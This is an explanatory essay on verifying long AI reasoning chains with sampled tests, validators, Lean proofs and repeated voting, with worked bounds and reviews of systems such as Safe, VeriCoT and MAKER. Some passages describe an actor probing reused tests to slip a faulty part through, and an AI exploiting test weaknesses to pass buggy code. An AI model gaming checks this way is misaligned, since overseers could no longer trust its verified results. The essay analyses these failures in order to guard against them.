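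In a constructed case, that information can break a step of the proof. In the 10-part example, at each of the first nine steps, the actor could submit 99 flawed proposals, each wrong on a different 0.1 percent of problems, and keep one correct proposal in reserve. Each flawed proposal has about a 1 percent chance of passing all 4,606 tests, so at least one of the 99 passes in about 63 percent of steps. When one passes, the actor learns that no test problem is in the 0.1 percent that the proposal gets wrong.

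For the tenth part, the actor proposes code that errs on every region it has found to be missing from the sample. This code is certain to pass. In about 98 percent of runs, the actor has found at least three such regions, so the tenth part's error exceeds its tolerance of 0.25 percent. Under the proof's bound, this should happen in at most 1 percent of runs.

The proof of Theorem 1 therefore doesn't cover reused samples. The theorem's conclusion may still hold, as it does in this example, where the nine regions together make up 0.9 percent of problems, well below the total of 2.5 percent allowed for the parts.

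A different argument shows that the conclusion holds more generally, as long as the actor sees only which proposals passed and the search never goes back. If we fix the actor's random choices in advance, each accepted part determines the list of proposals for the next one, so the possible runs form a tree with about 100^10 complete paths. The tree doesn't depend on the test problems, which determine only the path the search takes.

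Now consider a whole path instead of a single part. If the search returns it, all its parts were correct on all m problems. A path whose parts go wrong somewhere on more than ε/2 of problems does this with probability at most e^(−εm/2). Applying the union bound to all the paths gives

m ≥ (2/ε)(T ln k + ln(1/δ)),

or 2,027 problems in the example, including the few extra needed for graphs with fewer parts. This is less than half of 4,606, even though the union bound now covers vastly more possibilities. The saving comes from no longer dividing ε/2 among the parts, which is unnecessary if they have all passed on the same problems.

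A search that backtracks visits more nodes than its final path contains, so the count kT in Theorem 1 must include every proposal tested, even those on abandoned branches. If the list is fixed in advance, this adds little to the number of problems needed, and a million proposals would need 7,369. If the actor also learns from abandoned branches, the union bound must cover every possible record of which proposals passed. With 1,000 proposals tested and at most 50 passes, about 8,000 problems are enough.

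Researchers have used this way of counting in adaptive data analysis, the study of what happens when each question to a dataset depends on earlier answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves a bound for a method that answers with a public guess unless the guess is poor, in which case it uses the private data. The few corrected answers determine the entire sequence of questions, so the number of possible sequences stays manageable. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves. Its framework strictly limits the feedback an agent gets from the test set and spreads the failure probability over the possible histories of accepted changes.

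Language models, like programmers, do better when they can see the test case they failed. But each revealed problem multiplies the number of possible histories by up to m, so this richer feedback requires more problems. If the actor sees a failing problem after each of 990 rejections, the same argument requires roughly half a million problems. For arbitrary questions about averages over a dataset, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes an efficient method whose sample size grows with the square root of the number of questions. No efficient method can do much better. If the questions are fixed in advance, the sample size only has to grow logarithmically.

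Fresh samples are the simpler solution. If the critic draws a new batch for each part, what the actor learned earlier is irrelevant to the new test, and the original proof works. The 10-part example then needs 46,060 problems bottom-up or 23,030 top-down. The actor may study failures from earlier batches, but if it sees failing problems from the current batch before making its next proposal, that proposal must be tested on another batch. Fresh samples are probably the best choice when a program can generate problems at almost no cost, but they may be too expensive when each problem comes from real records or requires an expert to check the output.

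In two recent experiments, agents badly overfit reused data. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) had a system revise its own memory and its selection of evidence for a question-answering task, using the same 20 examples to propose and accept changes. After 10 rounds, its score on those examples had risen by as much as 24.44 points. On 100 separate test questions, its score was 5.06 points above its starting level after the first round, but 2.15 points below it by the tenth.

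*cua-speedrun* (2026) gave a coding agent results from six AI models on 107 computer-use tasks and asked it for a way to predict a model's full score from 32 of the tasks. Across 34 candidate methods, the prediction error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Both agents worked with very little data, and the coding agent saw a numerical error for each method rather than just pass or fail. PAC-reasoning with thousands of problems and pass-or-fail feedback should be much safer. Reusing data is also often less harmful than in the worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews earlier work that built new test sets for well-known benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new tests, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over, so overfitting to the old tests was probably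 not the main cause of the drop.

The same review discusses bounding overfitting by the length of the shortest model description that would satisfy an informed referee. A similar counting argument works for PAC-reasoning regardless of what feedback the actor received, because the union bound can cover every program up to a given length. For 2,000 characters of code over an alphabet of 100 symbols, with half of a 5 percent tolerance set aside, the bound requires about 370,000 problems.

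### Arbitrarily long chains and "System 3"

The PAC-reasoning paper has no experiments. It doesn't measure an actor's success rate or a validator's error rate, or compare its approach with an ordinary reasoning model. Its broader claims therefore depend on the theorems and on how realistic their assumptions are.

One such claim is that the framework allows arbitrarily long chains of reasoning with a controlled error. CTech's *Amnon Shashua's new AI venture aims to push the limits*, which covered the launch of the company behind the paper, likewise reported that such systems can stay accurate through long reasoning chains. The claim holds mathematically because, for any number of parts, a finite number of test problems is enough to control the error, and that number grows only slightly faster than the number of parts.

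The theorems don't ensure that the search will find anything, however. A part has to pass every test, so its error must be far below its tolerance. In the 10-part example, a part that errs on 0.1 percent of problems is well within its tolerance of 0.25 percent, but it passes all 4,606 tests only 1 percent of the time. To pass more than half the time, its error must be below about 0.015 percent. With 1,000 parts and 644,724 tests, the error must be below about 0.0001 percent. The critic could allow a few failures, but it would then need more problems for the same guarantee.

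Code can meet such a standard because a correct merge function gives the right output for every list. This is the framework's best answer to the argument that long reasoning must fail, since that argument depends on every step having a minimum error rate above zero, and correct code has an error rate of zero. The answer applies only to parts that someone can write as exact procedures. A part that has to judge whether a contract clause is ambiguous will probably be a call to a language model, and its error rate may stay far too high for a long chain.

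The validators also have to be more accurate when there are more parts. If each of 10 validators wrongly accepts its part's output on 0.5 percent of problems, this can add 5 percentage points to the final error, raising a tolerance of 5 percent to 10 percent. To add no more than 5 points over 1,000 parts, each validator's rate has to be at most 0.005 percent. More test problems don't help, because the validator repeats the same mistake on the same kind of output. The tests would also fail to detect a misreading of the task that affects both the actor and the validators.

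Summing the error bounds of the parts is most useful when nobody can check the whole answer, but someone can check each part and knows that correct parts make a correct answer. If someone can check the final answer, testing the finished program on new problems takes much less work than certifying every part, though testing the parts may still help in finding a program that works.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their kind of reasoning "System 3", extending the division of human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. They use the name for precise reasoning modeled on the scientific method, in which the actor's proposals are hypotheses and the critic's tests are experiments. This differs from having a model think for longer, because a test on new problems can reveal a mistake that the model would repeat each time it reread its own work. But coding agents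 already write programs, run tests and revise what fails. PAC-reasoning adds a calculation of how many tests are needed for passing them to be meaningful. This is useful, but the paper doesn't show that it amounts to a new kind of thinking.

In *Approaching super-intelligence*, a 2026 Globes interview, Shashua says that no complete verification mechanism exists outside mathematics, and that even in software no algorithm can determine whether two pieces of code mean the same thing. When the formal definition of a task differs from what people want, he says, an AI system looks for shortcuts and may exploit weaknesses in the tests, producing code that passes them but is full of bugs.

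## Building the check for each part

The theorems of PAC-reasoning assume the validators already exist, but someone has to build one for each part. The table lists five kinds of validator, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss | When to choose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | An exact formal statement and a proof of it | A difference between the formal statement and the intended one | The task has an exact definition and errors are costly |
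| Fast verification algorithm | A cheap test that defines a correct answer | Requirements that the test leaves out | Answers are hard to find but easy to confirm |
| Slow reference program | A trusted program, and inputs small enough for it | Errors that both programs share, and errors on larger inputs | Someone is rewriting working code for speed |
| Property tests | Facts that hold for every correct output | Wrong outputs for which those facts also hold | There is no full definition and no reference |
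| Physical experiment | Equipment, and time and money for each trial | Faults that the instruments can't detect | The answer is a claim about the physical world |

The order is only rough. A trusted old program is a better check than a flawless proof of a badly translated statement.

### How each kind of check works

A proof checker such as Lean rejects bad proofs, so the program that searches for proofs can be unreliable. An engineer might prove that a procedure is correct on every input, which removes the need for test problems. If that is too hard, the procedure could return a proof with each answer, so that a failure shows up as a missing proof instead of a wrong answer.

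Fast verification works for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Suppose a part computes the shortest distance from a depot to every junction in a road network where all roads have positive length. A validator can confirm the distances in one pass through the roads. For each road, it adds the road's length to the listed distance of the junction where the road starts. No sum may be less than the listed distance of the junction where the road ends, and every junction listed as reachable, other than the depot, must have an incoming road whose sum equals its listed distance. The depot's own distance must be zero. Say the roads are 1 km from the depot to A, 2 km from A to B, and 4 km from the depot to B. A claimed distance of 4 km to B fails because the route through A is 3 km. A claimed distance of 2 km fails because the roads into B give sums of 3 km and 4 km.

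Some fast checks are randomized. Freivalds' algorithm checks a claimed product C of two n × n matrices A and B by picking a random vector v of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. This takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for computing the product the usual way. Whatever the error in C, each random vector detects it with probability at least 1/2, so the probability that 20 independent vectors all miss it is below one in a million.

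Some requirements have no known quick test. A validator can easily confirm that a delivery round reaches every customer on time, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm in general that a large round is the shortest possible. The designer may have to settle for a weaker specification, such as a round that is on time and under 80 km.

A slow reference program avoids the need for such a test, but it limits the size of the test problems. If the reference can only handle networks of up to 10,000 junctions, the bound covers only networks up to that size. A fast program that counts roads in a signed 32-bit integer could pass all of those tests and still fail on a network with more than 2,147,483,647 roads.

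Rounding also complicates the check. Programs that add the same decimal numbers in different orders can get slightly different totals, so the validator has to allow a margin. Suppose a part scores the importance of a million web pages, with scores that sum to 1, and the validator accepts any score within 0.001 of the reference. If no reference score is above 0.001, a program that returns zero for every page will pass.

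Property tests are useful when there is no reference. The merge-sort validator in the previous section checked two properties, order and matching items, which together define sorting. With the order check alone, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Most tasks are harder to define by their properties. Unless the law makes exceptions, the tax a calculator computes should never fall when income rises and nothing else changes, but a calculator that uses last year's rates would also pass this test.

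The output of some parts can only be checked by experiment. For example, each trial of a procedure that chooses a glue for a given pair of materials means gluing a joint and pulling it apart. For one procedure fixed in advance, a tolerance of 5 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent require 93 trials, which a laboratory could probably manage. Thousands of trials for each of ten parts would usually cost too much. If the instrument wrongly fails 1 percent of good joints, even a perfect procedure passes all 93 trials only 39 percent of the time. Repeating each measurement helps with random noise, but a badly calibrated gauge will give the same wrong reading again.

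### What a blind spot does to the bound

Let e be a part's true error, as in Lemma 1, and let r be the share of its wrong outputs that the validator rejects. The tests can only limit how often the validator rejects the part's output, and this rate is at least r × e. If the tests show that the rate is at most ε, then

e ≤ ε / r.

False rejections don't invalidate this bound, because they only raise the measured rate. They make it harder for a correct part to pass.

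In the ten-part example from the previous section, each part had a tolerance of 0.25 percent. The table applies that tolerance to validators with different blind spots.

| Share of wrong outputs caught (r) | Largest true error consistent with a measured 0.25% |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0% | No limit |

If nine of the ten validators are perfect and one catches only 10 percent of wrong outputs, the parts' errors can add up to 4.75 percent rather than 2.5 percent. With the 2.5 percent set aside for a faulty decomposition, the overall limit rises from 5 to 7.25 percent. Testing the part with the weak validator on ten times as many problems (46,052) would bring the limit back to 5 percent.

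But this remedy works only if r holds for the procedure that the search accepts, and an average over many procedures can be badly misleading. Suppose an actor writes 100 incorrect sorting programs. Ninety return lists that are out of order, and ten sort correctly but drop repeated items. On lists with repeats, a validator that checks only the order catches 90 percent of the wrong outputs. But it accepts only the ten programs that drop items, and r is zero for those, so running more tests with this validator would not reveal the fault.

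The search therefore tends to select errors the validator misses, even if the actor isn't trying to fool it. Freivalds' algorithm avoids this problem because its catch rate applies to every wrong matrix. For most other validators, someone has to estimate r for the kinds of mistakes the actor makes.

One way to do this is to plant known faults and count how many the validator catches, which software engineers call mutation testing. If a validator catches every fault in a random sample of 300, r is at least 98.5 percent with 99 percent confidence, for faults of that kind. But planted faults may be unlike an actor's own. A better sample would come from the actor's wrong outputs, as identified by experts or a slower check, including those the validator accepted.

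Adding another validator helps if it misses different errors. Two validators that each catch 90 percent of wrong outputs catch 99 percent together if their misses are independent, but still only 90 percent if they miss the same ones. If an engineer misreads the specification, the reference program and property test they write from it could easily miss the same errors.

### WarpSpeed's rewritten graph library

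Checks are easier to build for a rewrite of existing code, because the old code can serve as a reference. In March 2026, doubleAI announced that its WarpSpeed system had rewritten every kernel in cuGraph, NVIDIA's library for analyzing graphs on graphics processors. A kernel is a small program that runs on such a processor, and a graph here is a network of points and links, like the road network above. The company reported that the new code was 3.6 times as fast on average, with every tested algorithm running faster and 55 percent of the kernels more than twice as fast.

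Checking a rewritten kernel requires test graphs and a way to judge the output on each one. The obvious method, comparing the output with the old code's, can reject a correct output that differs from the reference, as with the sorting helper in the previous section. If two routes to a junction are equally short, a validator that checks their lengths, as in the depot example, would accept either.

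The choice of test graphs matters just as much. If the generator makes only connected graphs, the tests will never catch a kernel that fails when some nodes can't be reached. A generator that makes only small graphs has the same limitation as a slow reference.

doubleAI's headline figures measure speed, and neither an ε nor a δ follows from them. A PAC guarantee for a kernel would have to say what distribution the test graphs came from, how many independent graphs the kernel passed, and how many candidates the system tried. If WarpSpeed had fixed a list of 1,000 candidates in advance and accepted one that passed on 1,152 random graphs, the bound for a finite list would give an error of at most 1 percent with 99 percent confidence, assuming a perfect validator. Even that would be a poor standard for a library that other programs may call millions of times. A fair comparison with rival coding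 agents would also need the same graphs for every agent, and a validator that none of them had used during development.

The public reports are not an outside check. Schweiger (2026), in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA's GPU Code*, attributes the results to the company. doubleAI's *WarpSpeed Just Beat Cursor* (2026) claims the top results on all four problem sets of a different kernel benchmark, which is not evidence about the cuGraph code. However, doubleAI has put the rewritten library on GitHub as a replacement that requires no changes to users' programs, so outsiders can compare it with the original on their own graphs.

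### Translating mathematical steps into Lean

A reasoning step in ordinary language has no earlier version to compare it with. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate each step of a mathematical solution into a Lean statement that, if true, supports the step. For a step that rearranges an inequality, the original inequality becomes the assumption and the rearranged one the claim to prove. Another model then attempts a proof up to 16 times, and Lean checks each attempt.

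Every step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, the translation failed, the system proved the statement, or the system translated the step but found no proof. A translation can fail because of the translating model or because the subject is hard to express in Lean, as geometry and combinatorics often are.

The researchers ran this system on solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, which is 70.6 percent, although the paper reports 72.2 percent. The other 29.4 percent includes steps that needed no check as well as failed translations, so the system failed to translate at most 29.4 percent of the steps. It proved 25,017 of the valid statements, or 81.2 percent of them and 57 percent of all steps.

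"Valid" here means only that Lean could read the statement. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated 18.6 percent of the statements as a poor match for the original step. If its ratings are right, about 13 percent of all steps became valid Lean statements that meant something else.

A strict validator would accept a solution only if every step that needed a proof got one. But if each proof succeeds 81.2 percent of the time, independently of the others, a solution that needs ten proofs gets all ten only about 12 percent of the time. Many of the rejected solutions would be correct, because a correct step can go unproved if the translation is bad or the prover stops too soon. A proved step is also only a weak sign that the final answer is right. Of the steps that the system proved, 56.7 percent came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4 percent of the steps that it translated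 but couldn't prove.

Safe therefore uses a small neural network to score the whole solution from its sequence of states, instead of applying a strict rule. It combines this score with that of a trained verifier and picks the best of five solutions. With Llama 3.1 on a 500-problem test from MATH, one attempt was right 49.1 percent of the time. Picking with the trained verifier alone raised this to 58.1 percent, and Safe raised it to 60.0 percent. Combining that verifier with another trained model, without any Lean proofs, reached 59.6 percent, so the proofs may have added very little here. They added more for DeepSeek-Math, where Safe reached 52.4 percent and the best combination without proofs reached 50.1 percent.

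Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step this way takes four to eight times as many model queries as using a trained verifier. The method also doesn't give an error bound, because the final choice depends on a learned score. Lean certifies individual statements, but the rest of the system still needs testing on fresh problems.

### Checking steps about law and medicine

Outside mathematics, much of the difficulty is finding the assumptions a step relies on. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A solver program then checks whether the step follows from the earlier statements, contradicts them, or does neither. If it does neither, a language model proposes extra premises from the source document or from common sense, and the solver checks that they are consistent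 with the earlier statements and enough to prove the step.

In their example, a child named Charlie was born in 2005, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year alone. The language model supplies the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.

Contrary to the paper's claim, the wrong step "Charlie is at most 15" would not contradict this premise, because "at most 18" and "at most 15" can both be true. The solver would find the step unsupported, and the language model would look for another premise to justify it. To prove the step wrong, the system would also need a lower limit on age, such as the fact that somebody born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. Without one, the system would reject the step only if the language model didn't make up a bad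 premise that supports it.

VeriCoT checked reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions, with these results.

| Questions | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

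Passing the check is good evidence that the answer to a logic puzzle is right, but for biomedical questions it raises the chance of a right answer by only about three percentage points. In the tax-law set, the check rejected most solutions with right answers, though some may have reached the answer by faulty reasoning. The most common reason for failure was a step without enough support, ahead of steps the system couldn't translate.

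Almost all the passes depend on premises that a language model supplied. A version of VeriCoT that didn't add premises passed only 3.3 percent of the logic-puzzle solutions, 2.9 percent of the biomedical ones and 0.6 percent of the tax-law ones. A model acting as judge found 83.9 percent of the common-sense premises in the tax-law set acceptable and rejected the rest, about one in six.

Feng and colleagues also gave the failed checks back to Claude and let it revise its reasoning. The pass rate on logic puzzles rose from 45.2 to 60.1 percent, but solutions that passed with a wrong answer also rose, from 2.7 to 6.0 percent of all puzzles. The check caught a smaller share of the errors in the revised solutions, so a value of r measured on the original solutions would have been too optimistic.

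### Proofs of the wrong statement

One of Safe's examples concerns a shirt that costs $14.40 after a discount of 60 percent. In the formal statement, the assumptions are that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, and the conclusion is that the original price is 36. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows. But Lean doesn't check the step from "60 percent off" to "0.4 times the original price", because that step is among the assumptions. If the translator had mistakenly written 0.6, Lean would also have confirmed an original price of $24.

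Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. If the statement assumed that the sale price was both $14.40 and $15, Lean would accept a proof that the shirt originally cost a million dollars. VeriCoT's consistency check is meant to prevent this, but it can't detect a false assumption that is consistent with the others.

Translation errors must therefore be counted in the validator's blind spot. If 2 percent of the formal statements that pass are mistranslated, up to 2 percent of the accepted answers may be wrong even though every proof is valid. To lower that rate, two people could write the formal statement independently and prove that their versions are equivalent. They could also test the definitions on cases with known answers.

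An advantage of research mathematics is that one statement may cover an argument of many pages. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model that found the arguments also formalized each of them in Lean. A mathematician who trusts Lean can believe the formal results without following the proofs, but still has to read each statement and every definition it uses, particularly if the same model wrote both the argument and its translation.

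OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On October 6, 2026, it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that only some have Lean proofs, and that OpenAI says some of the unformalized results could contain problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the formalized share at about 42 percent of the main results. Someone has to check the rest line by line. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

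The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science also reports. Lean would catch a sign error if the formal proof followed the written one. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because reviewers had had only a day to look for mistakes and some revisions only clarified conditions.

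## Reducing step errors by repeated sampling and voting

Many steps have no validator of any of these kinds. A system can still lower the step error by asking the model for the same step several times and taking the most common answer. This only requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. It works when the correct answer recurs across replies and the mistakes vary.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a modern form of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result. If n independent replies are each right with probability p above one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), which falls towards zero as n grows. If p is below one half, the majority of a large number of replies is almost certain to be wrong.

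A fixed number of votes wastes computation on steps where the first few replies agree. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, a system that instead keeps sampling a step until one answer has k more votes than any other.

### How large a lead is enough

Suppose there is only one possible wrong answer, so each reply is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. With k = 3, the right answer could win after the replies right, wrong, right, right, right. This sequence has probability p⁴(1 − p). If we swap right and wrong throughout, the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For a general k, the odds in favor of the right answer are therefore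 (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which gives

P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 99 percent and k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million votes. The right answer's lead grows by 2p − 1 per reply on average, so a vote takes about k/(2p − 1) replies, or 4.1 here. A majority vote over a fixed number of replies needs nine to be about as reliable.

For a chain of s steps to succeed with probability t, the per-step probabilities must multiply to at least t. Solving for k gives

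k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p) ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table shows the smallest k that gives at least a 90 percent chance of getting all of a million steps right.

| Step error | Lead k | Average replies per step | Success over a million steps | Success with a lead one vote smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
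| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% | 36% |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 98% | 81% |

The success rates are well above 90 percent because k, the required lead in votes, has to be a whole number. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the number of steps the system can handle by about p/(1 − p). When the step error is 1 percent, this factor is 99, and a lead of five votes is just enough for a billion steps.

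### The cost of longer subtasks

A single call could also carry out several steps, and the system could then vote on whole sequences. If a subtask has m steps, a reply gets all of them right with probability p^m. Its closest rival is a reply that makes one particular mistake and gets everything else right, which has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). The right answer is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as this rival, so the vote itself is as reliable as before. But most other replies match neither of the two and contribute nothing. Only a share p^(m−1) of the replies counts, so the number of steps the model has to generate is about

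s × k / (p^(m−1)(2p − 1)).

For a million steps with a step error of 1 percent and a target of 90 percent success, this works out as follows.

| Steps per subtask | Replies with the whole subtask right | Lead k | Steps generated in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 4 | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 90% | 3 | 3.4 million |
| 100 | 37% | 3 | 8.3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2 | 47 billion |

Meyerson and colleagues conclude that a task should be split into the smallest possible steps. Their formula supports this only roughly. Subtasks of ten steps come out slightly cheaper than single steps, because they require only 100,000 votes and a smaller lead is enough to win each one. The formula also leaves out two effects. The model must reread its instructions on every call, which favors longer subtasks, but its step error may rise as its reply gets longer, which favors shorter ones. The formula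 does clearly show that voting on very long replies is hopeless, because hardly any two agree.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests they cite, leading models working through the whole puzzle alone did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

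Each call in MAKER handled one move. The prompt gave the model the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that solves the puzzle: if the last move didn't move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The run therefore tested whether a model can carry out a known plan, not whether it can find one. No call saw the earlier history, so the self-conditioning reported by Sinha and colleagues could not occur, but the position would still have carried any accepted error into the next call.

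The researchers first estimated each model's step error on a sample of moves, then used the cost formula to choose among them. They picked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The o3-mini model made fewer mistakes, but the whole run would have cost more because its replies were so expensive. With gpt-4.1-mini, a lead of k = 3 was enough for a 95 percent chance of success.

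MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, and sampled again. Such replies were often a sign of confusion, though not all of them were wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disk lying under the smallest disk as free to move, counted three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

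The system got all 1,048,575 moves right. It would also have done so under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

This was a single run, and one success is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. The votes during the run are better evidence. After the third round, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. But a second run would pass through exactly the same positions, so we would learn little about other tasks even from many more successes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They chose it because every step has a known right answer and they can make the puzzle as long as they like.

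A related experiment used harder steps but far fewer of them. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120b computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, without a calculator in 196 dependent calls. One copy of the model kept track of the procedure, and for each operation three fresh copies did the arithmetic and voted on the result. The typical mistake was to subtract 2^32 once from a sum that required subtracting it twice.

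### Where extra votes make things worse

If the right answer has probability 0.4 at some step and a single wrong answer has probability 0.6, the formula gives the vote a 23 percent chance of picking the right answer with k = 3 and a 1.7 percent chance with k = 10. Requiring a larger lead makes the vote more likely to pick the more common answer, which here is the wrong one.

With one such step and k = 3, a million-step task would succeed at most 23 percent of the time, even if the other 999,999 steps were perfect. The average step error barely changes, since this step adds less than one in a million to it. A test on 10,000 random steps would miss the bad one about 99 percent of the time. The strong version of the argument that long reasoning must fail assumes a minimum rate of unrepaired errors, and voting does not remove that minimum at steps like this one.

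Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this failure in a puzzle that takes far fewer moves than the 20-disk tower. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of n pieces each along a line by sliding and jumping them, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, asked for one move per call, and applied MAKER's voting rule with k = 3. With 11 pieces a side, or 143 moves, voting raised the success rate from 14 to 76 percent. With voting, the model succeeded in only 16 percent of runs at 168 moves and in none of 50 runs at 195 moves.

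The model was nearly perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side, its error rate exceeded one half on a few. On the Towers of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8 percent at every step Pushkin and Abbé measured, for puzzles of up to 12 disks. MAKER's test puzzle was therefore unusually favorable for voting. Pushkin and Abbé didn't include MAKER's rule for discarding suspect replies, but they doubt it would fix the steps with error rates above one half. Their doubt seems reasonable, because a model can be confidently wrong in a short, correctly formatted reply.

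Voting can pick the right answer even when that answer has a probability below one half, as long as it is more likely than each single wrong answer. This can happen when the wrong replies disagree with one another. If the right answer has probability p and a wrong answer has a smaller probability q, the chance that the wrong answer ever gets k votes ahead of the right one is (q/p)^k. For example, if the right answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, accepting the first answer to lead every other by ten votes picks the right one at least 99.7 percent of the time.

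*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that merging different wrong answers into one never makes a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins, more likely to be right. In its example, the model answers correctly with probability 0.3 on each call and declines to answer with probability 0.1. A vote of 16 calls is right 7.4 percent of the time if all the wrong replies agree, and 88.7 percent of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

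This may have helped MAKER at step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other step. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the published examples of wrong replies, the model took the first disk in one list, number 14, to be the top disk, when the top disk was number 2, the last in the list. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg. One reply wrote disk 13 at the start of the peg's list and another wrote it at the end. MAKER compared the full positions as well as the moves, so it counted these as two different answers. If it had compared only the moves, both replies would have counted as votes for the same wrong answer. The right answer won, and further samples taken after the decision extended its lead.

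### Errors that samples share

When a system sends the same prompt several times, the replies are independent draws. People who call their errors correlated usually mean that some prompts have a much higher error rate than others. If one reply is wrong, the prompt is probably hard, so the next reply is more likely to be wrong too.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured random and shared errors on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Once a model's average error on each question was subtracted, its replies were almost uncorrelated, with correlations from −0.010 to 0.032. But the average errors were large, and different models tended to miss on the same questions in the same direction. Averaging more replies therefore reduces the random part of the error but not the shared part.

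MAKER's formula holds at each step if p is that step's own success probability. The risky assumption is that every step has the same p. A simple test is to count the steps where the first two replies are both wrong. The expected share of such steps is the square of the average step error rate plus the variance of the error rate across steps. If every step had an error rate of 0.1 percent, the whole run should have had about one such step.

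Meyerson and colleagues found many more than that when they accepted long replies and used a program to repair formatting mistakes. Discarding these replies reduced the number but hardly changed the average step error, because long replies were rare, so it mainly helped on the unusually hard steps.

Before the full run, the researchers asked gpt-4.1-mini for the same 10,000 random moves twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. They took this as a sign that the errors were sufficiently independent. But at 95 percent confidence, finding no double errors in 10,000 moves is consistent with about 300 of them in the full puzzle. A single step where the wrong answer is more common than the right one could have spoiled the run.

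*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models correlated errors with a random factor that affects all the votes on a question. Under this model, a majority vote has an error rate above zero however many voters there are. If each vote had a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the votes on a step had a correlation of 0.3 in this underlying factor, even unlimited voting would get about 11 steps in a million wrong. The chance of a perfect million-step run would be about 1 in 50,000. Meyerson and colleagues' formula, which assumes no such factor, gives a 99 percent chance of a perfect run when the winning answer must lead by four votes.

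A common rule of thumb treats N votes with an average error correlation of ρ as equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it to show that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent ones. By the same formula, the effective number at that correlation cannot exceed 3.3, however many attempts are made. These figures are averages over problems, so the effective number for any one problem may differ.

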